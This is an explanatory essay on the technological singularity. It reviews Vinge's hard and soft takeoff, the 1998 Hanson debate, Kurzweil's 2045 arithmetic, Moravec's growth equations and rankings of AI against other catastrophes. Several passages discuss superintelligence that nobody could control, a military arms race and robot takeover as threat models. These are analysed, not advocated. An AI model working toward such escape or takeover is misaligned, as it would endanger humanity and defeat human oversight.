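In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described two possibilities for how long the transition would take. In a soft takeoff it lasts years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff it is over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious precursors. He did not specify which levels of ability mark the start and end of the transition, which AI researchers later tried to do.

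In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that most of his friends found a hard takeoff unbelievable. It frightened him, but he took it seriously. In the open debate of 1998, he had ranked a very hard takeoff, through vast numbers of small networked devices, as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that no singularity would happen because nobody would learn to manage the complexity of software.

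Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the two reasons Vinge gave in 2008 for thinking the singularity could happen quickly. The first was a computer worm called Slammer, which he recalled had spread across the world's vulnerable machines within about 20 minutes, so something that lived on the network could move very fast. The second was the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings far more quickly than other animals could. A mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals might produce a similar runaway change.

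Neither the Slammer worm nor the rise of humans gives much support for a takeoff in 100 hours. Slammer spread in minutes by copying itself onto computers that shared a flaw, but it did not improve as it spread. A takeoff also requires the program to improve, which may take experiments, new chips or long training runs. The rise of humans was fast compared with evolution, but still took many thousands of years. To scale that down to an afternoon, Vinge needed estimates of how much faster the new minds would work and how much thinking speed had limited progress, and he had neither.

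Vinge thought a hard takeoff would resemble a natural disaster, or a literal explosion, more than a social or technological change. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. Snow collects on a slope, or strain builds along a fault, until a small disturbance releases it all at once. People may know that the slope is dangerous without knowing when it will give way. Likewise, AI research might accumulate for years without producing anything superhuman, until one experiment worked.

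He concluded that such an event was quite possibly "beyond any rational planning". That goes too far, even by his own comparison with earthquakes. Nobody can predict when the next large earthquake will happen, but geologists know where the faults are and roughly how often they slip, and engineers design buildings accordingly. A first hard takeoff would be harder to plan for, because there would be no earlier ones from which to estimate a rate or learn which precautions work.

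A harmless-looking experiment or a company's marketing coup might set off a singularity, but Vinge worried most about an arms race, a scenario he had sketched in 1998. Two states run military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeds first wins for good. Each spies on the other with increasingly good technology. In the final hours, with the two programs level, both states take very big risks. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". The danger comes from each side's fear of losing, so neither machine has to be hostile, but both sides must believe that second place is worthless.

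Despite all this, Vinge called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", though he added that it was not a sure thing and could itself be catastrophic. One alternative in his talk was a disaster of the kind the astronomer Martin Rees had described in *Our Final Hour*. Another was Murphy's Counterpoint, with civilisation living on thousands of years of old software. Vinge thought the singularity likelier than the Counterpoint, but he left open whether disaster was likelier than both. In 1998 he had found self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario", fearing that the peaceful 1990s were a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available.

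Vinge did not think that governments could stop the singularity by banning research. He had argued in 1993 that each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. He hoped to steer toward a soft takeoff through IA, which might let people keep up with events and exercise some control. But IA for individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", he warned in the magazine version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). His friend Mike Gannis argued that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point. His answer in 2005 was to encourage public research and spread the benefits of IA as widely as possible.

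### The 1998 debate

The economist Robin Hanson wanted the singularity examined more closely than it usually was. According to the introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open debate ran on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could match human intelligence. These critics mostly accepted that possibility for the sake of discussion and disputed his claim, put most strongly in the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity.

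Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, responded that predicting the future requires only judging some outcomes more probable than others, not being certain. A superintelligence, for example, would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light. Nor could it build a machine that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists proved impossible in 1982 using principles known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve even at modest sizes, on quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. People can use results like these to rule out some futures without understanding how a superintelligence thinks.

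Economics seemed more useful for predicting what the new minds would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He also expected their values to come from their makers, unless somebody made a serious mistake. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he thought the need for money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies would hold a superintelligence back.

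Predictions based on physical limits are more likely to hold, but they leave an enormous range of futures open. The speed of light, for example, doesn't determine whether people will still have jobs. The economic argument is more informative, but it depends on a less certain assumption, that there will be separate agents with lasting interests of their own. In a 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies, superhuman minds merge, divide and share what they know, and the losers of a contest continue as part of the winners. Economists could still study scarcity in such a world, but they would find it much harder to identify who was trading with whom.

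Hanson challenged Vinge's comparison, in which people would understand superhumans no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans are capable of it, and not because they rank a certain distance below humans. He added that people in groups understand things that none of them understands alone. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman is not much deeper than a person and simply has extraordinarily good intuition.

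By the end, Vinge was defending a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson, in *Singularity* (1998), found this hard to dispute and questioned the timing instead. He wrote that most people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable in a billion years, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If Vinge's reason was that faster processors speed up progress, Hanson saw two problems. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and computers had since become vastly faster without much increase in growth.

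Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers had probably been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter yet, but that they might dominate it within a few decades. Hanson was not persuaded that this would be enough. If total computing power was what counted, and it kept growing at its existing rate, the economy might double every two years, which would be astonishing by historical standards but still nowhere near as fast as 100 hours.

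Vinge declined to say much more about speed. Hanson finally gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a fair summary of Vinge's definition. The dramatic parts of his forecast, the date and the speed, were separate opinions that he had argued for only by analogy.

### Unpredictable to whom?

The unpredictability Vinge described comes from the gap between a forecaster's mind and a smarter one, so it shrinks if the forecaster's mind improves. Vinge acknowledged this when he told Orban that the limit might be "a moot point" if people become smarter along the way, an objection the roboticist Hans Moravec had made to him in 1982. By contrast, on the standard reading of quantum theory, nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, however clever they are and whatever they measure. The edge of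 a black hole is a good comparison for Vinge's limit after all, because it hides the inside only from observers who stay outside.

An event is unpredictable to a particular forecaster, but whether that forecaster can predict it is still a matter of fact. Ultraviolet light, for example, is invisible to ordinary human eyes but visible to bees. It could likewise be a fact that no unaided human can predict what a superintelligence will do.

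Whether prediction is possible also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A spectator who could not guess Deep Blue's next move could still reasonably expect it to beat any amateur. Finney made a similar point with butterflies, which understand nothing about people but avoid them as they would any large animal, and so get right the one thing about people that matters to them. People might likewise predict some broad effects of superhuman minds without following their reasoning. Bostrom objected that if people could predict nothing, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Vinge's own advice to aim for a soft takeoff makes sense only if people can tell, at least roughly, which actions lead to which futures.

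In *Re: The Singularity*, a message from July 1998, Hanson observed that predictions always get harder the further ahead they reach, whatever year they start from. If Vinge's limit marks a special date, a five-year forecast that crosses the singularity should do worse than another five-year forecast that doesn't.

Researchers could check this by scoring five-year forecasts each year on comparable questions. If Hanson is right that the future only gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, the average error should stay about the same. If Vinge is right, it should rise as the singularity approaches, and rise most where AI does most of the work. A rise would not prove Vinge right, though, because faster change also produces more surprises in five years. To tell whether the cause is faster change or minds beyond human understanding, researchers would have to check whether people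 can understand the surprises afterwards. A proof that no mathematician expected but many can follow requires only a fast or tireless mind. A machine that works reliably but that the best human engineers cannot explain, even after years of study with its designer's help, would be much better evidence for the kind of mind Vinge meant.

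## Ray Kurzweil's singularity: a forecast for 2045

Ray Kurzweil's singularity is a future period in which technology changes so fast that people can keep up only by merging with it. Vinge asked what people could know about a world run by greater minds, whereas Kurzweil expects people to become those minds, using robots the size of blood cells to link their brains to computers. He is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print and recognising speech, and he joined Google in 2012. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a general audience. *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020) puts its sales at 255,000 copies.

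*So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), a set of questions and answers about the book, describes two stages. First, machines match the range and subtlety of human intelligence, which Kurzweil expected by 2029 and called "just the precursor". The machines then redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, until no one can keep up with progress without enhancing their own mind. He dated this to 2045.

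Kurzweil's account includes Good's self-improving machines and Vinge's limit to prediction, but the limit applies only to people who stay as they are. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), he called these people MOSHs, for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", and thought the superintelligences would be "transcendent servants" who looked after them.

### The law of accelerating returns

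Both dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He introduced it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out at length. It makes three main claims:

- An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to create the next, so it speeds up. DNA gave living things a way to record their designs, and computers help engineers to design better computers.
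- As a technology becomes more useful, people put more money into it. The growth rate then rises too.
- Any single method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs quickly and levels off. When one method runs out, another takes over, and the overall growth continues.

Kurzweil treats biology and technology as one long process of accelerating change. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. He estimated that a major change in technology took a century or two by the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He also estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000.

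Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computers. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 machines, starting with those used for the 1890 American census. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Meanwhile, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but thought three-dimensional circuits or something similar would continue the trend.

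Four successful changes of method make a fifth more likely, but they don't establish a law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that Kurzweil turns a trend into proof that the singularity is inevitable. Kurzweil expected the trend to last because of competition. His own speech recognition company could sell the previous version of its software for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and couldn't give away the version before that. He wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop companies from making machines more intelligent. Competition explains why companies keep trying, but not why they should keep succeeding at the same rate. Aircraft makers have competed since the 1960s, and airliners fly no faster than they did then.

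Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model of the law. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to all the computing in use, N × V. If N stays constant, W grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of W, and W's growth is doubly exponential.

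The solution printed in the essay is wrong. It has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which simplifies to a^(bct²), so its percentage growth rate rises only linearly. The equations do have a doubly exponential solution, and the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers has that form. A more serious problem is that spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so the extra acceleration must eventually fade.

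### Moravec's infinity

The roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar ingredients and got a very different result. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, chose units that removed the constants and reasoned as follows:

1. Each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, because a better algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's benefits. So V = exp(W).
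2. In the past, people added knowledge at a steady rate. W rose in a straight line and V rose exponentially, as in Moore's law.
3. Suppose that computers now do all the work, and add knowledge in proportion to their speed. Then dW/dt = V = exp(W).
4. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and zero when it arrives. Speed reaches infinity at t = 0.

In this model, V grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the growth exponent p is 2, almost the same as in the doomsday equation for world population.

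Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people would keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtook them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution looks like Moore's law while V is small and becomes a hyperbola once V is large. It reaches infinity exactly one of the old doubling times after computers begin contributing as much new knowledge as people do. If computer speed had always doubled every two years, that would take two years.

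Moravec himself called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of it takes longer to search. He tried weaker assumptions, and to his surprise most of them still led to infinity. In one, the speed of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, so total computing power grows as W². With the human contribution included, W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Growth slowed to exponential only when he reduced total computing power to W. He found the cases between W and W² hard to solve and guessed, perhaps jokingly, that growth in some of them might be too fast to compute.

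Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge, and published the exchange on his website in 2001. He preferred to make the growth of knowledge proportional to W log W, which lies in the gap that Moravec had found difficult. This has a simple solution, W = exp(exp(t)), which grows doubly exponentially but is finite at every date, so Kurzweil's preferred model has no mathematical singularity.

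In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the singularity will look like a rupture in history to people with present-day minds. He again calls the word "singularity" a metaphor in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

Squaring log W in the doubly exponential equation is enough to make growth reach infinity at a finite date. A doubly exponential law can also be the faster of the two in practice. With the same constant in front, W log W gives faster growth than a hyperbolic law with p = 1.1 for every W from about 3 to about 3,000 trillion. No plausible set of data could settle which equation is right. Physical limits rule out an infinitely fast computer, but they would also stop a doubly exponential curve.

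Moravec's equation singles out one moment, t = 0. Kurzweil chose a doubly exponential curve, which has no such moment, so he had to decide how much growth would count as a singularity.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his calculation. In round numbers, it goes like this:

1. One human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
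2. Ten billion brains, slightly more than the number of people alive, perform 10²⁶.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of the whole human race.
4. By then the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000.
5. So the computers built in a single year will perform 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

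Kurzweil thought a billionfold expansion would be profound enough to call a singularity. By his figures, the world would already be adding computing power equal to that of the whole human race each year in the early 2030s, but he didn't count that as a singularity. AI Impacts questions this, because if machines as capable as all of humanity arrive every year, it is hard to see why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion.

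Changing the threshold by a factor of a thousand would move the date by only about seven and a half years. Kurzweil said that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, so his figures imply a doubling about every nine months until 2045. At that pace, a threshold of a million would have moved the singularity to about 2037, and a threshold of a trillion to about 2052. Kurzweil used the same reasoning to defend his estimate of the brain's capacity, arguing that even a large error would not shift the dates much.

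The growth rate matters much more. If doubling takes 16 months instead of nine, the step from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes 44 years, and $1,000 doesn't buy the capacity of the human race until about 2064.

Kurzweil now says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. The formula in his 2001 essay implies an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times as much. In 2001 he stressed that the 49 machines he plotted did not form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, because the growth rate was itself growing. In a Science Friday interview about the new book, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means exponential growth at a constant rate.

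Kurzweil also writes that the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. No exponential curve has such a part, because the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes.

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045, but the event he predicts has become smaller. In 2005 he predicted that the machines built in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024 he predicted that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold". Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, which summarises a more recent podcast, gives a thousandfold increase. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since the first compares machines with humanity and the others describe an enhanced mind. Even so, a forecaster who has lowered his estimate of the growth rate should either move the date or explain why the old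 one still holds.

Kurzweil's most famous forecast includes a rather slow takeoff, with sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. When Yudkowsky asked about this gap during the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil replied that one machine able to pass for human would not tear the fabric of history. Companies would have to build many more of them, improve them and combine them with nanotechnology, which would take time. In his view, human-level AI "merely" allows technology to stay on its exponential path, whereas believers in the intelligence explosion expect it to break that path. In Moravec's equations too, the curve changes shape when computers overtake people.

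### Human-level AI by 2029

The earlier date, 2029, has held up far better. In 1999 many observers thought machines would never match people. In 2018, according to Kurzweil, AI experts in a survey still expected it to take until about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved to 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026.

Kurzweil has a bet on the question with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. The test is a version of the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece. To win, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and also do as well as at least two of its rivals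 when the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem.

Kurzweil and Kapor's version of the Turing test is far harder than the usual short one, because two hours with a determined expert gives a machine many more chances to slip up. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass Kurzweil and Kapor's version before 2030. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide its strengths to pass, since instantly answering a hard mathematics problem would reveal that it wasn't human.

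Kurzweil has since made his forecast harder to meet by adopting a stricter standard for human-level AI. According to Lifeboat Foundation, he now says that such AI must have expertise in thousands of fields and be able to combine ideas from them, whereas passing the Turing test only requires matching an ordinary person. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that he still expects human-level AI in 2029.

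Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave one of the best early arguments against such dates in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He had no objection in principle to thinking machines, but he doubted the timing because hardware trends are little help in predicting how long it will take to find the missing ideas. AI Impacts similarly complains that Kurzweil never expressed software progress in years to compare it with hardware progress.

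Kurzweil argued in 2005 that scientists would be able to copy the brain's methods. He said the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, which would give scientists working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, and that insight was growing only linearly. Linden was right about the brain, since scientists have no such models and no robots travel through people's capillaries to map the brain's connections.

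But AI did not need them. Engineers trained larger and larger neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks developed abilities that nobody had programmed. In 2001 Kurzweil had also suggested that computers would learn by reading all the world's literature, which is close to what happened. Aaronson has since acknowledged that Kurzweil's faith in raw computing power, which he had found absurd, turned out much better than he expected. Kurzweil may well be right about when AI will reach human level, even though he was mostly wrong about how. That is some evidence for his general view that people find uses for plentiful computing power, though one accurate date would not be enough to establish it as a law.

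His wider record is harder to judge. By his own assessment, which he gave to Fortune (2017), 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct. He named self-driving cars as a miss. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, they rated fewer than half true or mostly true. For his 2019 predictions, the share was about a quarter.

### The countdown chart

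*The Singularity Is Near* also includes a famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, the other shows how long the next one took to arrive, and both are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, as the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few years.

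Critics such as the biologist P. Z. Myers complained that Kurzweil had chosen milestones to fit his pattern. Kurzweil replied with a second chart, based on 15 lists by other people and institutions, which showed the same pattern. This answers the complaint well, but the people who made the lists may all share a bias. They know recent history in much more detail, so they list the telephone and the computer separately and treat a million years of stone tools as one item. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because only old milestones can have long gaps after them. A milestone from 1,000 years ago can't have been followed by a gap of more than 1,000 years.

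The chart's straight line shows hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. Such a line appears if each gap between milestones is half of the time left before the right-hand end of the chart, so that milestones come 1,000 years before the end, then 500, 250 and 125. Taken literally, the chart puts a finite-time singularity at the "present", which is just the point from which Kurzweil counted backward.

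Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, corrected this in 2018 by letting the end date vary. For Kurzweil's milestones, the best fit was a hyperbola that reached infinity in about 2029. The physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a similar list, which gave 2027. Both dates are very close to the doomsday equation's 2026.87, and Korotayev concluded that a single simple law had governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years. Since population growth had already slowed, he took the date as a turning point after which change would gradually slow, rather than as an explosion. Johansen and Sornette interpreted their own end date similarly. The 2029 result matches Kurzweil's date for human-level AI by coincidence, because Kurzweil got his date from estimates of computing power and the brain.

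Korotayev's refit improves the mathematics but uses the same milestones. If people always remember the recent past best, any list compiled around 2000 will imply an end date shortly afterwards. Lists of great events compiled by scholars in 1900 would provide a fair test. They should also imply a date in the late 2020s if Korotayev's law is real, but one in the early twentieth century if the pattern comes from memory.

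Theodore Modis, the physicist who had gathered most of the 15 lists, drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. He argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long, and that the growth of complexity was more likely to follow an S-curve and was already near its steepest point. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he and Modis disagree about whether a new S-curve will always follow the last.

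### Religion in technical dress

Many critics have seen the singularity as a religious idea in disguise. The philosopher John Gray compared it to apocalyptic myths in which a world-changing event interrupts history, and people often jokingly call it "the rapture of the nerds". Kurzweil's forecast resembles religious prophecy in offering a date, freedom from the body, an end to compulsory death and, for the unenhanced, benevolent higher beings. He has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day recreate him.

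Kurzweil has also used religious language. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that evolution moves toward greater intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as having all of these without limit, and that freeing the mind from biology may therefore be "an essential spiritual quest". He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and in the last of them intelligence spreads through space and turns ordinary matter into computers. He argues that a species needs only a few centuries to go from its first computers to expansion at close to the speed of light, so any older civilisation would already be here. Since nobody has seen one, he concludes that humanity is probably the first.

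Directly after the passage about God, Kurzweil replies that words like "destiny" and "spiritual quest" describe the end result and are "not the basis for these predictions". He bases them on the trend in technology, which results from thousands of small commercial improvements. In the first chapter of the 2005 book, available from The Kurzweil Library, he promises that people will live as long as they want, which he calls "subtly different" from living for ever.

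The reply is fair but incomplete. An idea can resemble a religious one and still be true, and the arithmetic about computers is no better or worse because an optimist did it. But hope can affect a forecast, and Kurzweil's statements about ageing suggest that it has. In 2001, at 53, he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people who lived until then might avoid dying of old age. Life expectancy in rich countries has grown far more slowly. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a 2024 forecast that moves the threshold, now known as "longevity escape velocity", to 2029. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports his latest date, 2032, when he will be 84, and adds that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced.

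The joke that fusion power always stays the same number of years away does not work for AI. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 30 years off in 1999 and is three years off now. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) makes the comparison anyway, reprinting the economist's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". AI forecasters in general also don't seem to choose dates that they might live to see. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for that pattern in a collection of published predictions in 2012 and did not find it.

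### The movement

By the time Kurzweil's book came out, a small movement had formed around the word "singularity". It began with the Extropians, a group centered on a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell founded in California in 1988. They wanted longer lives, greater intelligence and fewer limits of every kind. Their mailing list included many of the people who later shaped the debate about AI, such as Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Extropians treated the singularity as one idea among several and argued freely about what it meant.

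Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two supporters from the technology business. The founders took the singularity to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and the institute first aimed to build the AI that would start it. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to believe that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute turned to that problem instead and later changed its name.

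The two camps even disagreed about who counted as a "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky used the word for someone who works to make the singularity happen and go well. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. A reader who is convinced but does nothing is therefore a Singularitarian only under Kurzweil's definition.

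In 2006 the Singularity Institute helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. The conference ran every year until 2012. Its speakers included sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and people who worked on ageing or robotics. The word "singularity" covered almost any large change that technology might bring, which helped to attract an audience but made it difficult to say what the speakers disagreed about.

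Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It was never an accredited university. It offered a ten-week summer programme, in which students planned projects to help a billion people, and expensive short courses for executives. It taught "exponential technologies", which included solar power, 3D printing and gene sequencing as well as AI. Executives could use what they learned without believing in superintelligence or a singularity in 2045. In 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from Yudkowsky's institute.

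## Advanced AI beside volcanoes, nuclear war and financial crises

People who compare the singularity with other disasters usually mean Good's intelligence explosion, which they fear would produce a superintelligence nobody could control. Vinge likened its arrival to an avalanche or an earthquake. Philosophers, economists and government researchers have compared advanced AI with other hazards in more detail. Some rank it at the top of the list and others well down, in large part because they measured different things.

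### Disasters with and without a recovery

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sets out the most influential scheme, which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Genocide is local and terminal. A worldwide recession, even a major one, is global but endurable, because people eventually recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

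This puts the worst financial crisis on record in a different class from a hostile superintelligence. According to *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, American output fell by nearly 30% in the Great Depression, and the world's financial system suffered for about five years. Bostrom would call both that and a world war fought with conventional weapons endurable, though he stressed that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

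Bostrom separated existential risks from endurable disasters because people have learned to manage the latter by trial and error. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, for example, the United States began to insure deposits. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so people must take precautions beforehand, based on forecasts. Bostrom therefore defined probability as the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They later established that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people had to decide with the knowledge they had.

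He also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered disease. He offered this ranking as a basis for discussion. Nanotechnology is not first in any of the later rankings described below.

The mathematician John Casti took a more cheerful view of collapse in his popular book *X-Events* (2012). An X-event is a rare, extreme event with a very large impact. Blogcritics counts eleven in the book, including a long internet outage, nuclear war, economic collapse and a takeover by intelligent robots. According to Kirkus Reviews (2012), Casti sets aside asteroid strikes and concentrates on disasters that he thinks people can prevent or soften, such as the crash of 2008.

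Casti usually explains such events by a mismatch in complexity between systems that depend on each other. In *X-Events and Social Processes*, he writes that Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 because its assets had become too complicated for the bank to value, so it could not convince the market that they were sound. People trying to supervise a superintelligence would face an extreme mismatch of this kind.

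Casti summarised his method in a talk reported in the National Research Council's *Can Earth's and Society's Systems Meet the Needs of 10 Billion People?* (2014). He thinks analysts cannot predict the trigger of an X-event, such as Lehman's bankruptcy, but can study the conditions that make a trigger dangerous. Sornette says much the same about crashes. One of Casti's conditions is what people believe about the future, which he measures with share prices. Of 26 American presidential elections with a clear market trend in the preceding week, the party in power won all 19 that followed a rise and lost all seven that followed a fall.

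That record is striking, but it is about elections, which have fixed dates and usually two possible winners. It doesn't help much in estimating the chance of a robot takeover, which has no date and may never happen. Casti warned that he did not yet have a full working theory.

He also argued that X-events are necessary for progress because they clear away institutions that are no longer useful. His most extreme example is the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and made room for the animals from which humans evolved. The dinosaurs never recovered, and Bostrom's scheme is meant to distinguish such catastrophes from those that the victims can recover from.

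*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* models recovery directly by projecting 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade, to 2075 under five scenarios, which include runaway AI, a world war and an escape of synthetic organisms. In the model, the world economy recovers within 25 years from any single catastrophe, but several in quick succession produce a depression with no visible recovery. The first result is weaker than it looks because the model partly assumes recovery. Most of its shocks slow growth without reversing it, and it doesn't count deaths.

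### What the rankings measured

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, by the economists Noy and Uher (2022), opens with Queen Elizabeth II asking at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the 2008 financial crisis coming. Economists were also unprepared for COVID-19. To explore what else the profession was missing, Noy and Uher reviewed research on four hazards that might be much worse: solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values. They concluded that AI most likely poses the greatest risk and is also the hardest to predict.

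The figures come from very different kinds of evidence. For solar flares, the evidence includes past magnetic storms. The Carrington Event of 1859, which disrupted the telegraph, was roughly three times as powerful as the 1989 storm that left six million people in Quebec without power for about nine hours. Researchers usually expect a storm the size of the Carrington Event about once a century, though one estimate of the rate is roughly ten times lower. A severe storm today might cost up to 5.6% of world output in the first year, or perhaps much less, since some engineers expect only short power cuts.

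Noy and Uher had only opinions to rely on for AI. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk, participants gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the highest figure for any hazard they considered. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, and 0.01% each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes. By his estimates, AI is a thousand times as likely as supervolcanoes to cause such a catastrophe. But people who attend such a conference, or write books about existential risk, are probably more worried than most.

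In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reprints it. The signatories called on the world to treat preventing human extinction by AI as a priority, along with other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but it gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it doesn't rank the danger of AI against that of pandemics or nuclear war.

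The most thorough official comparison came a year later, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation. Congress had passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers reviewed published research and described each hazard's effects on deaths, ecosystems, the stability of society, and people's health and control over their lives. They looked beyond deaths because they thought a hazard that killed few people but brought civil society to a halt could still be a catastrophe.

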